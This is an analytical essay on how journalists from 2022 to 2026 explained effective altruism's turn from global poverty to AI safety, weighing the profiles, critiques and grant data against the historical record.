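# Journalism on effective altruism's role in building the AI safety movement

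## Effective altruism, AI safety and the main accounts of them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. It began among philosophers and students in Oxford around 2009, and its early members became known for giving to charities that hand out malaria nets. It has since become a main source of money, staff and arguments for the AI safety movement, which is made up of researchers, funders, advocates and policy staff trying to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The two movements overlap, but many effective altruists work on poverty or farm animals, and plenty of AI safety researchers would reject the EA label.

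Since August 2022, journalists have tried to explain how effective altruism, a charity movement, came to help build the AI safety movement. They agree on much of what happened but disagree, often sharply, about why.

### The ideas

The most careful definition of effective altruism comes from William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and one of the movement's founders. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) divided the idea into two projects: working out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and acting on the answer. "Good" means, as a first approximation, wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition includes no requirement about how much anyone should give up, and 80% of the movement's leaders surveyed in 2015 wanted none. MacAskill also rejected the common belief that effective altruists trust only randomised trials. They have to rely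 on other kinds of evidence and argument for questions such as the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, which no trial can measure.

This definition isn't tied to any particular cause. MacAskill can therefore call work on AI an application of effective altruism, while a reader who thinks effective altruism is essentially about helping the global poor will see it as a departure. In practice, members look for problems that are large, neglected and tractable (meaning that extra effort would make a difference). *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, applies these criteria to both global poverty and AI. Malaria nets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments of rich countries will often spend over $1 million to save a life. A few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human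 values even when they match or surpass human abilities, while hundreds of thousands or more work to make the systems more powerful.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. A stronger version holds that improving the long-run future is the key priority. The weaker view allows for other key priorities, so someone who holds it can still give most of their money to malaria charities.

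An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The second kind includes outcomes that people survive, such as a world in which AI systems have permanently escaped human control. Longtermists give these risks great weight because the loss would be irreversible. People who aren't longtermists can also fear such a catastrophe because it might kill everyone now alive.

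Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, a guide from the movement's careers-advice charity, has the example of a rescue with a 10% chance of saving 100 people and, otherwise, no effect:

0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0 = 10 lives

The same arithmetic can make a small cut in the chance of extinction look better than a certain but limited gain, because so many lives are at stake. Critics object that this reasoning justifies almost anything for a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Some defenders of AI safety answer that the probabilities they have in mind are no smaller than those that lead people to wear seatbelts. The staff of 80,000 Hours would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world's future and a 49% chance of destroying the world, even though the arithmetic favours taking it. They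 also warn against large gambles with money, because a second $10 billion does less good than the first.

Earning to give means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* puts the usual donation at 20–50% of salary and requires that the job do no harm. Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, who worked as a software engineer at Google. A donor who earned $250,000 and gave away half could fund almost two charity chief executives at $65,000 each. The page once featured Sam Bankman-Fried as well, but he now appears there as a warning, and the charity's staff write that they felt ashamed of having promoted him.

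### The people and organisations

MacAskill and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher, founded Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. MacAskill then co-founded 80,000 Hours, and on 3 December 2011 seventeen people chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism for the umbrella body over both groups. They included Ord, MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later made grants at Open Philanthropy and then ran the FTX Future Fund. Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, came out in 2020, and MacAskill's case for longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, followed in August 2022.

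Holden Karnofsky came to the movement from the United States, where he and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell, which searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In a 2016 essay quoted in Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would back work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He now works at Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

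Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was the most famous example of earning to give until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. In its last year, FTX financed a longtermist grant programme called the FTX Future Fund. Effective Ventures was the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and related projects when FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures matters because the movement has no leader or official spokesperson, so a claim about what "effective altruism" knew or did has to be about particular people and legal bodies.

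The rationalists are the online and Bay Area community around the website LessWrong, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long warned that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. They were discussing AI risk before effective altruism had its name. Many people belong to both communities, which makes it hard to say which influenced the other.

### The accounts, 2022 to 2026

The first accounts were Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022) and Naina Bajekal's *Want to Do More Good?* (2022), both profiles timed to MacAskill's book. After FTX collapsed, Charlotte Alter reported from inside the movement in *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried Years Before FTX Collapsed* (2023), and Michael Lewis wrote *Going Infinite* (2023) with long access to Bankman-Fried. Other reporters covered the movement's funding and recruitment. Nitasha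 Tiku reported on universities in *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), and Brendan Bordelon reported on Congress and the federal agencies in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). *The Wall Street Journal* published *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (2023) when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

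Longer criticism followed in Leif Wenar's essay *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024) and two books, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025).

A second wave of coverage came in the autumn of 2026, when heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name. Beatrice Nolan and Forlini (2026) examined those attacks in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Wang (2026) took the opposite side in *INVESTIGATION*, published in a conservative student newspaper. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a dispatch by Thomas Urbain of the news agency AFP, gave the views of the movement's own leaders. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November drew a different group of critics, who think effective altruists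 are too close to the industry or too rich. Torres (2026) wrote *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* before the listing, Williams (2026) wrote *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* on the day, and Shultz (2026) wrote *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* the day after. Jacobin published Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) on 23 November.

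| Date | Author | Outlet or publisher | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Lewis-Kraus | *The New Yorker* | A movement that set out to help the global poor now worries about runaway AI |
| August 2022 | Bajekal | *TIME* | A small giving movement has grown rich and turned towards the far future |
| March 2023 | Alter | *TIME* | Leaders heard repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried years before FTX fell |
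| July 2023 | Tiku | *The Washington Post* | Billionaires' money draws students at elite universities into work on AI risk |
| October 2023 | Lewis | W. W. Norton | Bankman-Fried sincerely set out to make a fortune and give it away |
| October 2023 | Bordelon | *Politico* | Advisers paid with Open Philanthropy money steer AI policy towards remote dangers |
| November 2023 | Staff reporters | *The Wall Street Journal* | A split over effective altruism fuelled the crisis at OpenAI |
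| December 2023 | Quillette | *Quillette* | The movement left proven work on poverty for speculation about AI and the far future |
| March 2024 | Wenar | *Wired* | Confident calculations hid the harms of aid and encouraged recklessness |
| April 2025 | Becker | Basic Books | Longtermism and fear of superintelligent AI rest on weak science and suit billionaires |
| May 2025 | Hao | Penguin Press | Belief in all-powerful AI, hopeful or fearful, resembles a faith and helps companies gather power |
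| 18 September 2026 | Torres | *Realtime Techpocalypse* | Effective altruism is a dangerous cult and Anthropic is basically part of it |
| 23 September 2026 | Nolan and Forlini | *Fortune* | Opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider anxiety about AI |
| 29 October 2026 | Wang | *The Stanford Review* | Effective altruists planned a campaign to win public support for a government-mandated AI slowdown |
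| 9 November 2026 | Urbain, for eNCA | AFP | The movement is growing again after FTX and wants to explain itself better |
| 19 November 2026 | Williams | *AI Frontiers* | The movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI |
| 20 November 2026 | Shultz | *Hard Reset* | Anthropic's listing has enriched effective altruists, which is bad |
| 23 November 2026 | Davis, for Jacobin | *Jacobin* | Most of the movement's money now sustains its own circle in the tech industry |

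### Facts, causes and forecasts

These accounts mix claims of three kinds, and each kind needs its own evidence.

Grant databases, dated messages, court testimony and company filings can settle statements of fact about events and amounts, though much depends on what one counts. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. Two weeks later Davis reported that Coefficient Giving had put nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants into long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, against about $150 million for global health. Both statements may be true, because Davis counted one grantmaker in one year, while Robinson seems to have meant the whole movement's giving over a longer period, which would include the many individual donors who follow GiveWell's advice.

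Causal claims are harder to establish. To show that one thing caused another, a reporter has to show that it came first, trace how it led to the other through particular people's decisions, and give some reason to think that things would have gone differently without it. Journalists can often do the first two, but they usually can't do the third, and neither can many historians. Torres, for instance, writes that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried, and begins with Bankman-Fried's 2012 lunch with MacAskill. The lunch could help explain why he went into finance as a student, but it does much less to explain why he later took his customers' money, since other people followed the same career advice and committed no fraud.

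Wang could be right about every link between funders, nonprofits and political committees and still be wrong about the cause. People who already fear AI apply for the same grants and join the same groups, so a dense network can form without anyone planning a campaign. To prove premeditation, Wang would need a plan from before the campaign began, or a witness to one. Davis takes his spending figures as a sign that the movement exists largely to support its own subculture, but grantmakers who sincerely thought AI was the greatest danger would spend much the same amounts. Decisions where the two motives would favor different applicants could help separate these explanations, such as a choice between a well-connected insider and a stranger with the better proposal.

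Checking a forecast takes only time, provided that the author said clearly what would happen. In December 2023 Quillette predicted that Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk, then some hundreds of millions of dollars in total, would rise considerably, and the 2025 figure shows that it did. Torres predicted in September 2026 that Anthropic's listing would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. The listing has made many of the company's staff rich, but it is not yet known how much they will give, or to what. A forecast can also come true for reasons its author never considered, so a correct prediction is only weak evidence for the causal explanation behind it.

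Some of the language in these accounts fits none of the three kinds. Whether a movement has "lost its way" depends partly on where one thinks it should have gone, which archival evidence can't settle, but the history behind the phrase can be checked. In most accounts, malaria nets came first and AI later, and the usual explanation is mission drift, meaning that a movement that began with global poverty was drawn away from it. Yet Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation argued for the overwhelming importance of the far future, was among the seventeen people who chose the movement's name in 2011, and the rationalists were already arguing about AI by then. The same sequence would also have occurred if concern about AI had been there from the start and had lacked only money.

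## How the 2022 profiles explained the turn to AI risk

The story that effective altruism began with malaria nets and later turned to AI reached a mass readership in August 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. Dylan Matthews, who had been writing about effective altruists since 2013, published a long essay in Vox on how the movement had changed. *TIME* ran Bajekal's *Want to Do More Good?* (2022) as its cover story, and *The New Yorker* printed Lewis-Kraus's profile *Do Better* (2022), known online as *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*. Rebecca Ackermann's more hostile feature, *Inside effective altruism*, followed in MIT Technology Review in October. FTX collapsed a few weeks later, so all four writers were describing a movement that still expected Bankman-Fried's billions.

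### From malaria nets to AI

The story starts in 1972, when the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up luxuries to save strangers abroad. Matthews traced how Toby Ord added numbers to this argument. Around 2005, Ord was writing a student essay on Singer's question when a colleague showed him a study of health programmes in poor countries. The best were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. A donor who gave $50,000 to the best could therefore do ten times as much good as one who gave $50 million to the worst.

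But once donors start comparing causes, they have no obvious reason to stop at health. Bajekal used neglectedness to explain the move beyond it. Future generations can't vote or lobby, and MacAskill told her that donors and governments spend much more on humanitarian aid abroad than on preparing for pandemics, making AI safe or preventing nuclear war.

Expected value pushes the same way, and harder. Matthews cited an estimate that 100 trillion people could live in the future if humanity lasts as long as a typical species of mammal. Suppose that a project cut the chance of extinction by one in a million:

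0.000001 × 100,000,000,000,000 = 100,000,000 lives

MacAskill's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, over its whole history, was about 100,000 lives. Researchers could test only the nets, though.

The third step is usually an argument from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" and founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom argued that the loss from extinction would include all the people who might have lived later as well as everyone alive. Matthews gave an older version from Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher. Parfit compared peace, a war that killed 99% of people, and a war that killed everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that killed everyone would end human history.

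The movement then gained billionaire donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz met GiveWell's staff in 2011, and by 2021 Bankman-Fried was a billionaire too. In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated very roughly that the movement had $46 billion available and was spending 1% of it a year. Effective altruists complained that they had more money than good uses for it, and Matthews presented the far future as one possible use. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given out $132 million by the end of June.

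Many effective altruists ranked AI above other catastrophic risks because they thought it was both close and dangerous. Matthews cited a 2022 poll in which leading AI researchers gave about even odds that AI would surpass humans at all tasks by 2059. He expected to be alive then, and remarked that this was "not even the long-term future". That weakens his account, since a danger that close would also worry people who aren't longtermists. Some effective altruists had urged MacAskill to skip the philosophy and simply warn people about extinction, and he answered that he could do both. Longtermism may therefore have been only one way people came to worry about AI, and the rationalists got there more directly.

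### Where the four accounts differ

The writers defined longtermism differently. Bajekal used MacAskill's weaker definition, which is compatible with funding malaria nets, and noted that he had donated that year to a project against lead poisoning in children. Ackermann, in MIT Technology Review, defined it as the belief that unlikely but existential threats are humanity's most pressing problems, which implies that malaria is less pressing.

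The profiles also disagreed about when AI became part of the movement. Ackermann gave the movement three "parents": applied ethics, philanthropy and speculative technology, by which she meant early AI research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky. She also counted Bostrom's work on threats to humanity among the movement's philosophical origins. In her account, AI was therefore present from the start, although she too thought that longtermism had only recently moved from the fringes to the front. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* similarly said that the movement had "always shared philosophical DNA" with longtermism, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices with Bostrom's institute in 2012.

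Matthews wrote that the movement was becoming more longtermist as it grew richer, which leaves open whether one caused the other. Bajekal reported that Open Philanthropy gave away more than $440 million in 2021, a third of it for global health and development and 28% for longtermist work. Bajekal also reported that the Future Fund, which gave mostly to longtermist causes, had committed more than $130 million within four months of opening. That is roughly what Open Philanthropy spent on such causes in all of 2021. Much of the turn that readers saw in the summer of 2022 therefore came from one new fund, while Open Philanthropy, the older and larger donor, was still giving more to global health than to longtermist work.

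Ackermann's sources went further and suggested that donors had shaped the ideas. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, told her that a few key funders with "a very particular ideology" select, consciously or not, for the ideas they like. On this account, funders could keep backing people who share their outlook until those people make up most of the field, without any conspiracy. Bankman-Fried's case complicates this explanation, because he chose a lucrative career after meeting MacAskill in 2012, long before he had the money to influence the movement.

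Two of the four writers had a personal stake, and both disclosed it. Bajekal signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2014 and gives away about 15% of her pre-tax income, but she had never been to one of the movement's events before she began reporting. Matthews had also signed the pledge, and effective altruism had inspired him to co-found Future Perfect, the section of Vox that published his essay. In 2015 he had thought fear of AI ridiculous, but by 2022 he believed he had been wrong. He still had not started giving to work on AI, because he knew that malaria nets help, whereas a grant meant to make AI safer might speed up its development.

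### Lewis-Kraus's doubts

Lewis-Kraus asked whether something other than good reasoning had carried the movement to AI. Several of his doubts came from people inside it.

Lewis-Kraus wrote that the community's priorities were "prone to capture by its funders". Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, complained to him that everybody was now in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, and had to listen to three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried "because he's the one with all the money". She and Kemp had written a paper in 2021 that criticised the field's faith in technology, and senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures could cost them grants. Torres (2022) recounted the episode in *Selling "longtermism"*, a commentary for Salon. Cremer later took her concerns to MacAskill and told Lewis-Kraus that he had listened "perfunctorily and done nothing".

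The movement's dependence on its donors became clear within days of FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022, when Fortune (2022) described grant recipients scrambling to fill holes in their budgets. There is less evidence for the stronger claim of capture, which means that donors' wishes overrode the movement's own judgement. Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund and MacAskill was on its staff. A donor who hires a movement's philosophers to choose his grants may be capturing them or deferring to them, and the list of grants would look much the same in either case.

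Lewis-Kraus also worried about the money effective altruists spent on recruiting others. It could make sense to spend thousands of dollars on recruiting the next Bankman-Fried. If one recruit in a million went on to give away $10 billion, each recruit would be worth $10,000 on average, and almost any perk would pay for itself. Lewis-Kraus heard of laundry services for student groups and of "retreats to teach people how to run retreats". He saw some resemblance to multilevel marketing. Josh Morrison, a kidney donor who founded a pandemic-response organisation, had written on the movement's forum about "the Ponzi-ishness of the whole thing".

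This doubt has held up well. The model recruit turned out to be a fraud, so the calculations had left out the harm that a very successful recruit could do. Effective altruists had also bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, wrote in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that when she asked the Centre for Effective Altruism about the purchase in October 2022, it asked why she wanted to know. She answered, heard nothing more, and got the title deeds from the public land registry. In 2026, Jacob Davis complained that the movement mainly funds itself, which is Lewis-Kraus's worry applied to larger sums.

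The dissidents also told Lewis-Kraus not to take the leaders at their word, since people who judge actions by their results might say whatever had the best results. He found some of the talk of secret documents and ruthless councils overstated, but he described a core group that controlled public messaging and debated, for instance, how to explain that climate change probably mattered less than runaway AI without sounding like "denialists or jerks". He wondered whether MacAskill had taken him swimming in a freezing lake to seem less calculating. Gleiberman later listed more than a dozen guides on how to talk about the movement, and found that the Centre for Effective Altruism advised members to consult it before giving interviews. This confirms that leaders managed the message but doesn't show that they lied, and many charities' press offices give the same advice.

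His last doubt was about how convenient the conclusion was, since a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists had decided that people like them were best placed to save humanity's future. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who works on the technology's present harms, made a similar point when she told Ackermann it was "very strange" to decide that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. One effective altruist retorted that experts can't win, because people who warn about a field look like cranks if they work outside it and self-important if they work in it. The retort is fair, since a self-serving conclusion can still be correct. Nothing that happened to the movement's money or reputation after 2022 could settle this doubt, because the answer depends on how dangerous AI is.

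Lewis-Kraus did not side with the dissidents in the end. He wrote that the movement could look from outside like "a chipper doomsday cult", while its members felt they were only working out how to divide limited resources, which most charities and governments do with too little thought.

### The campaign for the book

Three of the four features appeared within days of one another, as MacAskill's publicity team had intended. Months earlier, he had told effective altruists that he wanted to use his book's launch to promote longtermism widely and get journalists talking about it. He asked them to order early because advance orders count as first-week sales and could help the book reach the *New York Times* bestseller list, which would bring more attention. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the movement, opened *Book Review* (2022) by recalling that he had ordered a copy in March as asked,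 forgotten about it, and been puzzled when it arrived. He attributed the publicity to a rich and well-organised movement's decision to "burn 'long-termism' into the collective consciousness".

Abie Rohrig ran the campaign. In a forum thread, *Order the recent TIME Magazine issue about effective altruism*, Rohrig discussed how to advertise to likely readers without showing the same people so many ads that they got sick of them. The campaign's cost is uncertain. Torres put the promotional budget at roughly $10 million, but an effective altruist who looked for the source of that figure couldn't find one.

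Reporters got generous access. Bajekal met with MacAskill in Oxford in July and had lunch at Trajan House, which his colleagues shared with the university. The glass-walled building had a nap room and vegan caterers, and she contrasted it with the basement where a dozen of those colleagues had once lived on bread and hummus. The contrast vividly shows that the movement had grown rich, but it doesn't explain why the movement chose AI.

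To explain the turn to AI risk, the journalists relied a good deal on MacAskill. While promoting his book, he wrote that longtermism had "initially left me cold", and that he had come to it slowly after years of raising money for bed nets. In Gleiberman's view, MacAskill's promotional campaign reinforced a simplified history that Bajekal, Lewis-Kraus and Matthews then passed on. A writer profiling one man is likely to treat his history as the movement's. MacAskill's memory is good evidence of how he changed his own mind, but much weaker evidence about the whole movement, whose other founders may have started from different concerns.

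In September 2022, Torres wrote that longtermism was being marketed to the public in a "media blitz", after longtermists had first courted governments and billionaires. The best evidence for this is a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill weighed a weaker and a stronger definition of longtermism. He thought the stronger one was "probably right" but chose the weaker one, partly because it appealed to more of the public, including policymakers, and would achieve most of what longtermists wanted. Bajekal's article in *TIME* used the weaker definition. It is hard to call this deception, because MacAskill had explained his reasons openly and also believed the weaker claim. Still, someone who learned about longtermism from *TIME* would not have known that its best-known advocate leaned towards a much more demanding view.

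Torres's claims about motives had weaker support. MacAskill's book barely mentions the digital people who might one day exist, although he had co-written a paper that put their possible number at 10⁴⁵ in our galaxy alone. When a reader asked why, he said that he had run out of space. Torres guessed that MacAskill was afraid of sounding crazy, which is plausible. Torres also counted the *New Yorker* profile as part of the publicity campaign, while relying on it for the story of Cremer's meeting with MacAskill. The campaign could attract a reporter's attention, but this reporter also interviewed the dissidents.

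### Bankman-Fried's grants to newsrooms

Bankman-Fried was also paying for journalism. In February, ProPublica (2022) announced that a foundation run by Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe would give it $5 million over three years to report on pandemics and biosecurity. The same foundation promised the Intercept $4 million and gave Vox $200,000 for a Future Perfect project, and Bankman-Fried personally invested in Semafor, a news start-up (Anchorage Daily News, *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO*, 2022).

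Most of the money was either never paid or not kept. ProPublica had received $1.6 million and promised in December 2022 to return it. Axios' *Scoop* (2022), which broke that news, also reported that the other two payments would not be made. ProPublica reached an agreement with FTX's bankruptcy estate in November 2023. The Intercept had received $500,000 and was still deciding what to do. Vox had spent $14,000 and intended to return nearly all the rest once a restitution fund existed. Bankman-Fried denied trying to buy influence, as Fox News' *FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried denies he was trying to buy influence* reported.

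Of the four features, only Matthews's has a clear link to this money. The *Anchorage Daily News* did not list *The New Yorker*, *TIME* or *MIT Technology Review* among the recipients. Vox received its grant in August 2022, the month it published Matthews's essay, and he disclosed the grant there. He still criticised the donor, calling Bankman-Fried's $10 million effort to elect an effective altruist to Congress a "big optical blunder", and warned that the movement relied too heavily on a few very rich people. If anything softened his judgement, it was more likely his own history with effective altruism, which he said had changed his life over a decade.

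### How effective altruists received the New Yorker profile

Most commenters on the movement's forum liked the profile and thought it fair. One called it "neither hagiographic nor a motivated hit piece". Another thought it was essentially correct and that effective altruism was now powerful enough to deserve the scrutiny. This reader complained about gossip, such as the naming of girlfriends and buildings, and about Lewis-Kraus's suspicion over the lake. Lewis-Kraus had shown no such suspicion when he profiled a businessman with just as much reason to charm him. The same reader found AI risk "oddly underemphasised", although *The New Yorker* had advertised the article with a line about followers who "fret about runaway AI". Someone else regretted the attention to personal sacrifice, which many members don't regard as central.

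Readers elsewhere were less enthusiastic. In a discussion on the site Tildes titled *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, one reader felt that the rich were "tending to the needs of the rich" and solving the problems that suited their own biases.

The forum's approval is some evidence of accuracy, since its readers knew the movement of 2022 firsthand and had little reason to welcome the unflattering parts. They were less able to judge the history. According to a 2020 survey that Bajekal cited, the median effective altruist was 27, and so had been about 18 when the founders chose the movement's name.

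## What the record shows about the turn to AI risk

The mission-drift story is mainly a claim that poverty came first and AI later. In April 2023, eight months after the first profiles, Gleiberman argued that journalists had the order wrong. Reporters struggling to explain what had happened to the movement's focus on bed nets, she wrote, "inadvertently repeat an oversimplified and revisionist history". In her account, the movement's inner circle cared about AI and extinction from the beginning, and poverty was the cause it showed to newcomers.

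Separating three dates makes the dispute easier to settle: when people in the movement began discussing AI risk, when the movement's leaders made it a priority, and when money and members shifted toward it. Gleiberman's best evidence is about the first date, while the journalists were mostly writing about the third.

### Gleiberman's objection

Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's online forums without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 documents and based her paper on 4,836 of them. She distinguished two versions of effective altruism. The public version was an appeal to a wide audience to give to proven charities for the global poor. The core version's aims came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists, who hope technology will greatly extend human lives and abilities but worry that it could destroy humanity first. Phrases such as "doing good" were vague enough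 to cover both. People joined for the charities, came to trust the organisations, and in some cases moved on to AI, a process she described as a funnel.

One of her strongest documents is a 2012 post in which MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tend to arrive worried about poverty or animals, then hear the arguments about existential risk and are often convinced. This supports her account of recruitment, and it also describes mission drift among individual members. Someone who joined to buy malaria nets and ended up working on AI has changed direction, whatever the founders believed.

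Her evidence that anyone hid the second agenda is weaker. All the documents were public, and she herself described the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". She chose not to interview members because she expected guarded answers, so she can show what leaders wrote in different places but not why. Nick Beckstead, for example, talked to reporters about poverty in 2010 and 2011 while writing a prize-winning essay on existential risk. He may have been choosing the more attractive message, but poverty was also the honest answer, because the reporters were asking about Giving What We Can, whose pledge then covered only gifts "to fight poverty in developing countries".

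Effective altruism is also defined broadly enough that both versions could have arisen without anyone planning it, and Gleiberman did not doubt that people working on either cause were sincere.

### AI risk before the movement had a name

Gleiberman is right about when the idea arrived. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004. He was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he came up with the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped make its first logo. Ord credits Jason Matheny with introducing him to the figures on health programmes that led him towards malaria nets. Matheny had already argued in 2006 that reducing the risk of extinction was the most cost-effective way for donors to save lives.

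Carl Shulman, whom Gleiberman ranks among the movement's most influential thinkers, went further in a 2007 post on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians where Ord informally launched Giving What We Can the same year. He wrote that after years of study he had concluded that an AI with badly specified goals was the greatest existential risk. He was therefore increasing his "earnings capability" so that he could spend most of a large income on the problem. Shulman was planning to earn to give four years before MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours to promote the practice. Matheny was inclined to agree with him about AI but asked for something more rigorous to read, because people to whom he had forwarded Yudkowsky's essays were put off by their informality.

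Gleiberman found that people from GiveWell and Giving What We Can also talked to one another on LessWrong and similar sites before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed. In posts from 2010 to 2012, MacAskill included existential risk among the causes his organisations might support, and in 2011 it was part of 80,000 Hours' mission.

These documents don't prove that AI was already the priority. MacAskill could have listed existential risk as one respectable cause among several while being slow to accept longtermism, as he later recalled he was. Gleiberman's claim that effective altruism has "always been intensely focused" on this agenda fits Shulman and Beckstead well, but it fits Giving What We Can's poverty pledge poorly and the American half of the movement even less.

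### Karnofsky's change of mind

In May 2012, three months after the Centre for Effective Altruism was formally set up, Karnofsky, then running GiveWell, published a long LessWrong post criticizing Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He explained why he would not recommend it to donors.

Karnofsky did not say that AI was harmless, but he had three main objections to the institute's ideas. First, the institute hoped to work out a goal that would be safe to give to an extremely powerful AI, and he thought such a system would be dangerous however carefully anyone chose the goal. Second, he thought the institute had overlooked what he called "tool" AI. A tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, as mapping software suggests a route, whereas an "agent" acts on the answer itself. Third, he thought the institute's picture of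 the future depended on many separate assumptions all being true. He also thought the organisation had achieved little.

GiveWell had meanwhile begun to look beyond proven charities. In September 2011, with Tuna and Moskovitz's backing, it launched GiveWell Labs to explore projects that might well fail but could do an exceptional amount of good. The project became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and made its first longtermist grant in 2015. In 2016 Karnofsky made AI a priority, arguing that AI had at least a 10% chance of becoming as transformative as the industrial revolution within twenty years. Later that year he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and about the effective altruists who had urged him to take it seriously.

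Karnofsky's change of mind counts against both accounts. If the head of GiveWell was publicly arguing with Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, the movement's most important charity evaluator can't have been a front for the institute's ideas. But the donors don't explain the change very well either, because it came years after they began backing GiveWell. In the meantime, AI systems had improved quickly, and Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, in 2014. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) dated the field's rapid growth from that book.

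Leaders elsewhere turned to AI risk at about the same time. AI and other existential risks have topped 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016, and Gleiberman dated the leadership's more open support for this work to 2016 or 2017. The leaders therefore adopted AI risk around five years after the movement got its name and around six years before the magazines explained it to their readers.

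Some people took much longer to be persuaded. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used to run its grants for global health and wellbeing. In the organisation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalled that he had at first doubted that work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted its progress better than he had. The letter also credits the organisation with having "jumpstarted" the field in 2015. This somewhat overstates its role, since MIRI was much older and Elon Musk gave $10 million that same year to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other catastrophic risks.

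### Grants by cause

The figures available to journalists in 2022 showed less of a turn to AI risk than their stories did. *Historical EA funding data*, which Tyler Maule compiled that summer partly for Bajekal's article in *TIME*, tallies $2.6 billion in public grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. GiveWell raised $595 million in 2021, twice as much as in 2020, so money for the global poor was growing very fast just as journalists were reporting that the movement had moved on.

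The clearest breakdown of funding for a single year before the pandemic is 80,000 Hours' estimate for 2019. Global health received $185 million, or 44% of the total, farm animals received $55 million, and pandemic prevention and AI received about $40 million each. These figures are hard to reconcile with Quillette's complaint that new fixations had "supplanted" the old causes, or with the claim in Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* that the movement had abandoned the living.

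The balance of funding also did not tip immediately after FTX collapsed. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* extended the tally and adjusted it for inflation. Between 2022 and 2024, grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and existential risk, and 23% for animals. Jacco first concluded that the movement's giving was in steady decline and that AI was squeezing out global health. He withdrew part of this after readers pointed out missing data, including perhaps half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants for catastrophic risks.

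At the largest funder, however, the balance did change. Global health and development fell from a third of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2021 to about 18% of the 2025 grants that Davis counted, while the share for long-term and existential risk rose from 28% to about 58%. Davis's list totals $840 million and Coefficient Giving reported directing over $1 billion, but the missing grants would have to lean very heavily towards global health to reverse the result. So the movement's main donor did come to put AI and other long-term risks ahead of the global poor, but only after journalists had said it already did.

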